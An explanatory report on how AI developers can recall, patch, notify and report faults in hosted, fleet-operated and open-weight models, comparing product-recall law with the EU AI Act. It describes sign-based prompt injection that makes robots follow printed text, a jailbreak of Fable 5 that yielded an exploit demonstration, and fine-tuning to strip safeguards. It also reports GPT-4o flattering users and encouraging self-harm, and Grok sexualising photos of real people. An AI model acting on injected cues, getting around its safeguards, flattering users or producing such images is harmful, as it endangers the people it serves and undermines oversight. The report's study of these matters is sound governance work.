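# Duties to recall, patch, notify and report for hosted, fleet-operated and open-weight AI

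## What a developer can still do after an AI model is deployed

Makers of cars, medicines and software often learn of a fault only once people are using the product. Product safety and software law may then require them to do one or more of four things: recall the product (take it back or disable it), patch it (correct the fault), notify the people who have it, and report the fault to a public authority. AI developers face the same four tasks, but how many they can carry out depends largely on where the copies of the model are.

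Two OpenAI releases illustrate the difference. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. When the paper was written, people were downloading that model over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI has no reliable way to stop anyone from using those copies or passing them on.

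### Models, weights and systems

A modern AI model is, in practice, a large file of numbers, called weights, and a specification of the calculations to run on them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful, and after that they usually stay fixed. Anyone who has the file can run the model and can also alter it, most often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples.

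People rarely use a model on its own. A chatbot also has an interface, a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before each conversation), filters that block certain requests or answers, and perhaps a database for looking things up. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and the system as one or more models plus the interface, the configuration and whatever else surrounds them. Under these definitions, a system prompt belongs to the system, while an adapter (a small set of extra trained weights that a developer attaches to a finished model) belongs to the model. Filters can belong to either, since some have trained parameters of their own.

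The distinction between model and system matters for repairs because a developer may respond to a fault in the weights by changing only the system around them. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had collected to train the underlying model. The service came back after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy changed the service, but the data may already have affected the model. Changes to the system can still be very effective, and a filter is much easier to replace than a set of weights. But a filter works only while it is switched on, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove it.

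### Three forms of deployment

A *hosted model* runs on servers that its developer controls, and its weights stay there. Users reach it through an app or an API, a programming interface that lets other software send requests and get answers.

An *operator-owned fleet* is a set of machines running AI, such as robotaxis, that one company owns and updates remotely. Each machine may carry its own copy of the weights.

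An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. Many people call such models open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that this term often overstates their openness, since many releases leave out the training data or the full code.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats access to models as a spectrum from internal use only, through APIs, to full release, with a sharp break where the weights become public. A fleet belongs on the controlled side of that break, although its copies are out on the street and the company can reach them only over a network. In mixed cases, such as leaked weights or an open-weight model that a cloud company serves to its own customers, someone other than the developer may have the power to act.

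Several parties may be involved with one model. The developer trains it. EU law uses the term *provider*, which also covers a company that has a model or system built for it and supplies it under its own name, even free of charge. A host runs the model on servers for others; for a hosted model as defined above, the developer is also in charge of hosting. A modifier creates a derivative model by training the weights further, merging them with another model's or compressing them. A deployer uses an AI system in its own activity, such as a shop that puts a chatbot on its website. The user is the person who types the question or sends the parcel.

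One company can fill several of these roles. Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a company that builds delivery robots and runs them itself in the EU is both provider and deployer. With open-weight models, the roles tend to be split among different parties. Casper and colleagues note that these models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, in more than one country, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm.

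### A running example: the misread sign

Suppose a developer sells API access to a vision-language model (one that takes in pictures as well as text), uses the model to steer its own fleet of delivery robots, and has published the weights. The model has a fault that sometimes makes it treat text printed on a sign as an instruction. For example, a robot with orders to go straight on turns right when it passes a car park with a board reading "TURN RIGHT".

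The developer in this example is invented, but researchers have measured the fault. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave seven vision-language models a user's instruction and an image containing a conflicting cue, then measured whether the resulting plan of action moved towards the user's aim or the cue. Four were hosted models accessed through APIs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three were small models that can run on local hardware. The models often failed to use helpful signs, and those with better spatial perception tended to follow malicious signs over helpful ones.

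This fault is hard to fix because the robot should sometimes obey the sign. In Chang and colleagues' driving scenes, the same two words may direct traffic around a roadblock, belong to a car park, or come from someone trying to send the vehicle off a cliff. A patch that made the model ignore all signs would create a new danger, and the six existing defences they tested had roughly this defect. Their own defence interprets the scene before deciding what to do, as a separate step, and checks how far to trust a cue before the agent acts on it. It preserved over 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. These figures are best treated as approximate, since the main test of physical tasks used only 100 combinations of instruction and cue.

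The remedy adds components around the model without changing its weights, so the developer in the example could add it once to its own servers and send it out to its robots. The robots may also allow a second safeguard. According to the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a vision-language model often only suggests waypoints or steps, which a separate controller carries out. The owner could therefore have the controller reject a turn that leaves the planned route. People who downloaded the weights would have to hear about the remedy and install it themselves.

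### Five powers

Control over a deployed model consists of five powers: to stop the model, change it, see how people use it, contact its users, and verify that a fix is in place. A developer can hold some of these without the others. In the table, as in the example, the developer also owns the fleet. If another company owns it, that company holds most of the powers in the middle column.

| Power | Hosted model | Operator-owned fleet | Open-weight model |
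|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, by grounding the machines, provided they are in contact and can halt safely | No. The developer can close its own download page, but existing copies still run |
| Change the model | Yes, on its own servers | Yes, by remote update to each machine | Only by publishing a new version, which holders of the old one may ignore |
| See how people use it | Mostly: requests and answers, though not what customers do with the answers | Mostly: whatever the machines record and send back | Very little: download counts, public reports, what users volunteer |
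| Reach its users | Account holders, though not always the people those customers serve | Staff and customers, though not passers-by | Only by public announcement, without a full list of holders |
| Verify a fix | Yes, by checking its own servers | Yes, machine by machine, as each reports its software version | No |

A developer can restrict a model without switching it off for everyone. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists five "deployment corrections" from earlier work: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people may use the model, restrictions on features, restrictions on uses, and full shutdown. It warns that a careless shutdown could badly disrupt services that depend on the model. In the example, closing the API because of the sign fault would also cut off a customer who only uses the model to sort photographs. The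 milder corrections avoid this, but they all need someone who can control users' access to the model, and there may be nobody who can do that once the weights have been downloaded.

Zhang writes that once weights are public, a developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. This is true of copies that people already hold, but it slightly understates what the developer can still do. Taking a model off the main download sites makes it harder to find, and a corrected version will reach the users who want it. The developer cannot make anyone switch, however, and some users want to remove the safeguards altogether. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable them.

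Developers can forbid certain uses in the licence for their published weights, but users may not comply. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work despite an explicit prohibition. A licence may give the developer a claim in court against a known offender, but it does not help the developer find the offender or disable the copy.

Verifying that a fix has reached every copy is easy to overlook, since it takes almost no effort on a hosted model. Suppose the developer in the example publishes corrected weights and a million people download them. The developer cannot tell from the download count how many robots and apps still run the old file, or how many derivative models carry the fault under another name. The fleet's operator can count the robots still running the old software, although a robot that has lost its connection may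 keep running it until someone finds it.

These limits matter more because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the proprietary frontier by only several months.

EU lawmakers have started to take account of the difference. In July 2026 they amended the AI Act and, among other things, banned certain systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Recital 12 of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions tracking and reporting misuse as measures to expect from providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a web interface. Under the recital, when people get around the safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, even if the release was open-source. A recital guides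 interpretation but does not itself create a duty, and this one concerns a single prohibition.

### Remediation and disclosure

The four duties fall into two groups. The first is *remediation*, meaning any action that removes or reduces a danger in a deployed product, including recall and patching. A recall targets products that users already have, though its definition varies between laws, while a patch corrects the fault and leaves the product in use. Remediation also includes restricting a product's use or withdrawing it. Withdrawal stops further supply but does not affect copies already distributed, as would happen if OpenAI removed gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face.

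*Disclosure* means sharing what the developer knows about the danger. The developer can send users, customers or downstream developers a notice with instructions on what to do, and can file an incident report with a public authority about harm, or a danger of harm, involving the product.

A developer must be able to stop a model to recall it, and to change the model to patch it. In both cases, the developer must verify the result before it can declare the danger over. To notify people, it must be able to reach them. Reporting requires the least control, because a developer that has learned of an accident can describe it to an authority however it released the model. But the developer of an open-weight model sees so little of how the model is used that it may learn of an accident late or never.

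### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Both hosted and open-weight models can meet this definition, because it does not depend on how a model reaches the market, while a delivery robot's software counts as a system. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training content, and providers of the most advanced ones must also address risks of large-scale harm. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and which came out in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and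 security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on the Commission's list of signatories; Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, all of which have published prominent open-weight models, are not. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), it can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The rules for high-risk AI systems will apply only from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*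 (2026).

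## What the law means by a recall

In law, a recall usually covers more than taking a product back. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees most household goods, defines a recall as any programme of repair, replacement or refund. A carmaker also carries out a recall when it fixes a safety defect by sending new software to its customers' cars, without taking any of them back.

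A legal recall has up to five elements: a defect or danger that triggers it, a decision that the defect or danger exists, a notice to the people who have the product, a remedy, and a check on how many units received the remedy.

### Four recall regimes

The table sets out these elements in four bodies of law. Title 49 of the U.S. Code governs vehicle recalls, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) supervises. Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act governs recalls that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) supervises. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024 and covers consumer products where no more specific EU law does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises recalls of medical devices in the United States.

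| Element | US vehicles | US consumer products | EU consumer products | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A safety defect, or a breach of a federal safety standard | A defect that could create a substantial hazard, or a breach of a safety rule | The manufacturer has reason to believe that the product is dangerous | The device breaks the law that the FDA enforces |
| Decision | The manufacturer, or NHTSA by order | Usually the firm, in agreement with the CPSC, which can also order a recall after a hearing | The manufacturer, immediately, or a national authority by order | Usually the firm; the FDA can order a recall if serious harm or death is reasonably probable |
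| Notice | To NHTSA within 5 working days; to owners within 60 days of that report | To the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information; to the public, and directly to known buyers where possible | To authorities immediately; directly to all identifiable customers without undue delay, and publicly if some are out of reach | To the FDA within 10 working days of starting, if there is a risk to health; to hospitals and others that received the device |
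| Remedy | Free repair, replacement or refund, as the manufacturer chooses | Repair, replacement or refund | Normally a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund | Correction where the device is, or removal |
| Check | Eight quarterly reports, then three annual ones | Monthly progress reports | The firm tells authorities what it has done and, if it knows, how many units remain in circulation | Regular status reports, and checks with anything from all recipients to none, depending on the risk |

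In practice, companies begin most recalls themselves. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018), a CPSC staff document, describes the vast majority of the agency's recalls as voluntary, meaning that the company agrees to give notice and provide a remedy, and the agency helps it reach consumers. Federal law bars anyone from selling a product under a voluntary recall, as CPSC press releases note. If a company refuses to recall a product, the agency can publish a warning on its own. *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (2026), an opinion piece in Product Safety Letter, counts a record 422 CPSC recalls that year. According to the piece, the total would have been 541 if every company the agency warned about had agreed to a recall.

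The CPSC's power to compel the others is less certain than it was. When the Commission lost its quorum in 2025, it delegated virtually all its authority to its chairman, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions*. When the guide came out, no court had ruled on whether this was legal.

Vehicle law has the most detailed rules on remedies. A manufacturer that takes too long to repair a car must replace it or refund its price, less depreciation. If the manufacturer has not repaired the car adequately within 60 days after the owner brings it in, that counts as evidence that it has taken too long. An owner has no right to a free remedy if the first buyer bought the car more than 15 calendar years before the recall notice. A separate section of the U.S. Code keeps a manufacturer's recall duties in force if it goes bankrupt.

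The same law treats some fleets more strictly than private cars. A rental company must stop renting out affected cars within 24 hours of receiving the notice, or 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of its vehicles. If no permanent remedy is ready but the notice describes a temporary alteration that removes the danger, the company may rent the cars out after making it. A private owner may keep driving an unrepaired car, and an ordinary used-car dealer may sell one.

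EU consumer law gives customers more choice of remedy. A company may offer only one remedy if the alternatives are impossible or disproportionate, but not otherwise. Where customers can easily and safely carry out a repair themselves, the company may send them instructions, free parts or a software update. The recall notice must be headed "Product safety recall" and must avoid words such as "voluntary" and "precautionary", which could lead people to ignore it.

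The FDA's rules separate corrections from removals. In a correction, the firm repairs, modifies, relabels, inspects or destroys the device where it is used. In a removal, it takes the device elsewhere to do so. A manufacturer that installs new software on an infusion pump at the bedside is making a correction. If it takes the pump back to the factory to install the same software, that is a removal. Either can be a recall, so the FDA's approach suits software, which can be fixed without moving the device. The rules don't cover delivery robots, but the distinction carries over easily to the misread sign. The developer could correct its robots in the street by remote update or bring them back to a depot.

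### When no regulator has ordered a recall

American courts seldom require a company to recall anything unless a statute or an order requires it. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of case law many courts follow, set out the usual rule in section 11 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A seller is liable for harm from a failure to recall only if a government directive specifically required the recall or the seller had chosen to begin one. In either case, the injured person must also show that the seller failed to act as a reasonable person would in carrying out the recall.

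The Institute's main reason is cost. Manufacturers often make products safer when they redesign them, and improving a product would become very expensive if every improvement created a duty to recall the previous version. The Institute also argues that agencies are better placed than a court hearing one injury claim to gather data on a whole product line and weigh the effects of a recall. A seller that voluntarily undertakes a recall, however, must carry it out with reasonable care, because the recall may lead others, including a regulator, not to act.

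Under this rule, someone injured by a defective product can still sue over its condition at the time of sale, whether or not the seller had a duty to recall it. Warnings after sale follow a separate rule, covered in the section on notifying users. States also differ on the duty to recall. In *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995), the Michigan Supreme Court refused to create a duty to recall or repair an industrial press, while California's standard jury instructions allow a claim for negligent failure to recall or retrofit a product.

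Courts have not settled whether a model is a product. If a court treated it as one, the argument about improvements would apply well to AI, since developers release new models every few months and many people build services on the old ones. The argument about cost is weaker for a hosted model with a serious fault, because the developer can disable it without having to find its customers. For published weights, the rule on voluntary recalls could discourage developers from announcing recalls. A developer that announces one takes on a duty to carry it out reasonably, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to announce something more modest.

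### How many units a recall reaches

Recalls of ordinary products also miss many units. By the fifth quarter of reporting, manufacturers had remedied 61% of the vehicles in recalls that the major makers of cars and light trucks began between 2010 and 2022, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). The annual figure was lowest for recalls begun in 2015, at 52%, and highest for those begun in 2022, at 69%. The agency calculates the rate as follows:

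completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

Suppose a manufacturer recalls 1,000 cars, 100 of which have been scrapped, and repairs 600. The scrapped cars are deducted from the total, so the completion rate is 600 ÷ 900, or 67%, although the manufacturer has repaired only 60% of the cars it recalled. Cars that pass inspection without needing a repair also count as remedied. The numbers come from manufacturers, and NHTSA cannot verify either the repairs or the deductions. NHTSA's averages give large recalls more weight than small ones.

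A later study, NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), gives a similar average of 65.8% for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. Rates for individual recalls range from 0% to 100% in NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025, which records progress after eight quarters. Vehicle recalls have no end date, so these figures can still rise. More recent recalls are naturally less complete. By February 2026, owners had brought in 50.3% of the vehicles recalled in 2025, according to a commercial analysis described in Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025's recalled vehicles, report finds*.

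Age is the strongest influence on whether a recalled car gets repaired. Owners of cars up to three years old complete about 87% of recalls, partly because they still visit the dealer for servicing and the dealer knows how to contact them. Owners of older cars are harder to contact. Among unrepaired vehicles in older recalls, up to 30% change owner or address in a year.

Completion rates are also lower when owners wait longer to hear that a remedy is available. When manufacturers told owners within 60 days of reporting the defect, about 80% of the vehicles received the remedy, compared with about 50% when owners waited a year. These are raw averages, and the recalls with long waits may have been harder to complete for other reasons. But delay was also one of the three best predictors of completion in NHTSA's statistical model, along with vehicle age and manufacturer.

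The recall of Takata airbags, whose inflators could explode and throw metal fragments into the car, involved old vehicles and a shortage of parts. By the fifth quarter, Mercedes-Benz had completed 12.2% of its Takata repairs, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls. Australia reached 99.9% of affected vehicles after it temporarily banned unrepaired ones from registration. In the United States, NHTSA cannot force owners to get repairs. A government could not currently use the Australian method for published model weights, because nobody registers the copies.

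For consumer products, the equivalent measure is the correction rate, which GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines as the proportion of recalled units that a company has refunded, replaced or repaired. CPSC staff calculated an overall rate of 65% for 865 cases that closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016. As Williams notes, this rate includes stock still with manufacturers, distributors and shops. Companies can retrieve that stock far more easily than products in people's homes, so the rate is not directly comparable with the vehicle figure, although the two are similar.

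Figures for products already in homes are lower. In its *Recall Reality Report* (2024), the consumer group Kids In Danger found that only 22% of children's items recalled in 2022 had been returned, repaired or destroyed, according to WHIO-TV. About a quarter of the company reports it examined contained redactions, so the true rate could be somewhat different. GAO also found gaps in companies' reporting. Among recalls that closed between February 2016 and May 2020, only 61% of companies had filed their monthly progress reports more than three quarters of the time.

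How a company notifies its customers makes a large difference to how many recalled products are corrected. Registria (2018), which sells product registration services, cites CPSC data for fiscal years 2013 to 2016. The correction rate was 6% when companies relied on a press release and 50% when they contacted buyers directly. The method of notice probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because companies that have buyers' contact details may also sell more expensive goods, which people are more willing to return. Still, a public announcement is the main way to reach people who have downloaded a model, and the consumer figures give little reason to expect it to be very effective.

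A developer that publishes its model's weights could not calculate a meaningful recall completion rate, because it does not know how many copies exist or how many have been corrected or removed.

### Recall and withdrawal in the AI Act

Article 3(16) of the EU's AI Act defines a recall as "any measure aiming to achieve" one of three results for an AI system already available to deployers: its return to the provider, its removal from service, or the disabling of its use. Because the definition depends on the measure's aim, a provider that makes a serious attempt but misses some units has still carried out a recall. The General Product Safety Regulation also defines a recall by its aim, but mentions only the return of the product. Under Article 3(17) of the AI Act, a withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market.

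Neither AI Act definition mentions repair, so a software update that would be the remedy in an American vehicle recall is a different kind of measure from a recall under the Act. Article 20 lists recall separately from bringing a system into compliance. If a provider has reason to consider that a high-risk AI system does not comply with the Act, it must immediately bring the system into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its authorised representative. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

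Article 20 has a broader trigger than the older regimes but fewer details about what follows. A breach of the Act is enough to trigger it, even if nobody is in danger. But the article contains no fixed deadline, no right to a refund and no completion rate, and its list of people to inform leaves out members of the public affected by the system. The word "appropriate" partly fills these gaps, because a provider that could disable a dangerous system with one command would struggle to justify sending an email instead.

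Like the other high-risk rules, Article 20 will apply only from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI systems built into regulated products. For some of those products, existing product law may replace Article 20. The amending text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where that law gives equal or better protection, so that it can replace particular AI Act duties.

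### Can a developer recall published weights?

Article 93 lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where this is necessary and appropriate. A provider that does not comply risks a fine. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of one of the most advanced models offers commitments to reduce a large-scale risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

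The Act defines the recall of an AI system but not of a model. This hardly matters for a hosted model, since switching it off counts as disabling it on any sensible reading. But if a model's weights have been published, whether the developer has complied could depend on how "recall" is defined.

One approach is to apply the definition of a system recall to models. Returning the weights would then achieve nothing, since someone who sends back a file can keep a copy. The developer could still aim to take the model out of service by asking download sites to remove the original and its derivatives, asking cloud companies to stop running it, and telling everyone it can reach to delete their copies. These steps could count as a recall even if many copies survived. Closing only the developer's own download page would be a withdrawal.

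The borrowed definition also refers to systems made available to *deployers*, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. On a literal reading, a recall would not have to address hobbyists running the weights at home, which would be odd where the danger comes from private misuse.

"Recall" in Article 93 seems better read as a duty to make an effort than as a duty to achieve a result. A developer of published weights could never fully comply with a duty to achieve a result, and the Commission would be asking for something it knew to be impossible. The effort-based reading also matches the wording of Article 3 and the requirement that a request be appropriate. It is consistent with the July 2026 recital that ties corrective measures to how the provider released the system, although that recital concerns only one prohibition. However,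 the developer could comply in full while the dangerous model remained in wide use. A useful request would therefore have to name specific steps, such as which sites to contact and by when, so that the Commission could check whether the developer had taken them.

Recalling systems may reach some copies that a recall of the model would miss. A company that builds the published weights into its own high-risk product is the provider of that system and has its own duties under Article 20. It may also know where its machines are. In the sign example, a company that had put the downloaded model into its own vehicles could take them out of service if it learned of the fault. But this works only for identifiable companies whose products the high-risk rules cover.

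The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a similar list of measures. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory whose model poses unacceptable large-scale risks, or foreseeably soon will, commits to keeping it off the market, restricting its availability, withdrawing it or recalling it, as necessary. The signatory must also add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding. The code gives changes to licences and usage restrictions as examples of restricting availability. It does not explain how to recall a model whose weights are public.

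Under other parts of the code, developers do more of the work before release. Measure 7.2 has signatories describe, in their report to the Commission's AI Office, the foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold. A developer could use these conditions as predefined recall triggers. Measure 5.1's examples of safeguards include holding back the weights at first and widening access gradually as monitoring provides evidence. While the weights are held back, the developer can still disable the model for everyone.

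## Correcting or shutting down a hosted model

A company that hosts its own model can switch it off for everyone or use milder measures. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes the five kinds of correction listed earlier, from limits on particular users to full shutdown. It covers advanced models that people reach through an API or a similar interface, and excludes open-source models because such restrictions are largely unenforceable for them.

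The table gives examples of each kind and applies them to the misread sign.

| Correction | What the host can do | Against the sign fault |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list | Suspend customers who steer vehicles with the model |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | Little help, since one misread sign can cause a crash |
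| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can handle at once, stop customers fine-tuning it, or try to train a dangerous skill out of it | Add a step that checks each sign before the model acts on it |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from web browsing and other tools | Forbid steering until the fix is ready |
| Shutdown | Pull the current version and perhaps earlier ones, cut the power, destroy the model, or keep it offline until an independent review | Ends the danger, but also cuts off the customer who only sorts photographs |

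A host can combine these measures. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, political operatives use AI agents to destabilise a small country's government, and the developer brings back an hourly cap on prompts. Customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services, keep full access. In another scenario, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the developer can repair them. The developer considers letting approved customers keep access but shuts the model down completely, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

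A host can limit who uses a model and for what only if it knows both, and it may know only its direct customers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest identity checks, data-sharing policies and contracts that let the host impose corrections. They also want hosts to decide in advance what will trigger a correction, who will make the decision and what customers can fall back on.

### Undoing an update to GPT-4o

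OpenAI could correct its overly flattering GPT-4o update quickly because it still had the previous version. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model. The full rollback took about 24 hours because, OpenAI said, it had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

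Changing the system prompt was faster because it did not alter the weights, but it only reduced the fault. The rollback removed the faulty version.

OpenAI later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had no pre-release test for excessive flattery, and it released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off.

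Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault. If every version of a delivery robot's model misread signs, the developer would have to build a fix.

### Narrowing Grok's image editing

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, took longer to restrict a harmful feature. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Most of the targets were women, and some were children.

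On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation and editing through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. This limit on users was a poor match for the problem, since anyone willing to pay could still generate and edit images. People could also still use the separate Grok app and website. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid, and that it would block the generation of such images where they are illegal.

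The second step limited the capability, which suited the danger better. But journalists who tested Grok later that month could still get sexualised images of real people from it. A host has to apply a correction everywhere people can reach the model, and the filter has to work. xAI could have switched off image editing everywhere on the first day, so a lack of control over the model did not cause the delay.

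### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest example of a full shutdown involves Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

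Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone who found a small gap in the classifiers would usually get only harmless material through it. Anthropic also kept customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, techniques for getting past the safeguards.

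Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Amazon shared its findings with the US government on the evening of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

At 1 pm Eastern Time the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. The officials cited a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic left the models running. At 5:21 pm it received an export control directive from the Commerce Department, ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so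 it suspended both models for all users. Willison (2026), a developer who ran a script to see when Fable 5 would stop working, lost access at 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

The directive was formally a limit on users, but the government seems to have wanted a shutdown. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the models would have to go offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

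### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Another official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos.

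Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of Fable 5's cyber capabilities. Anthropic also suspected that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if governments recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

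Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people defending software normally ask.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could write the same exploit demonstration, and every model it tried did. These included its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All of these stayed available while Fable 5 was offline, and nobody could have withdrawn the downloaded copies of Kimi.

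Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its tests covered only what Amazon had reported, so they could not rule out a more serious jailbreak that would unlock abilities other models lack. That possibility is the stronger argument for the government's caution. But the shutdown probably did very little to keep this exploit from attackers.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they worked with several agencies on a fix. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the first changes inadequate, a US official told Axios. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In O'Brien and colleagues'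 terms, this partial restoration replaced a shutdown with an approved list.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and covers one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks in general. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

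Anthropic restored Fable 5 after the suspension with updated classifiers around it but did not change the model itself, as Zheng (2026) told customers of the cloud company Vercel in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*. The model therefore kept its underlying abilities, but users of a hosted model cannot remove the classifiers.

### What the correction cost users

For almost three weeks, nobody in the general public could use Fable 5, including Americans whom the directive did not mention. The security teams with access to Mythos 5 lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software.

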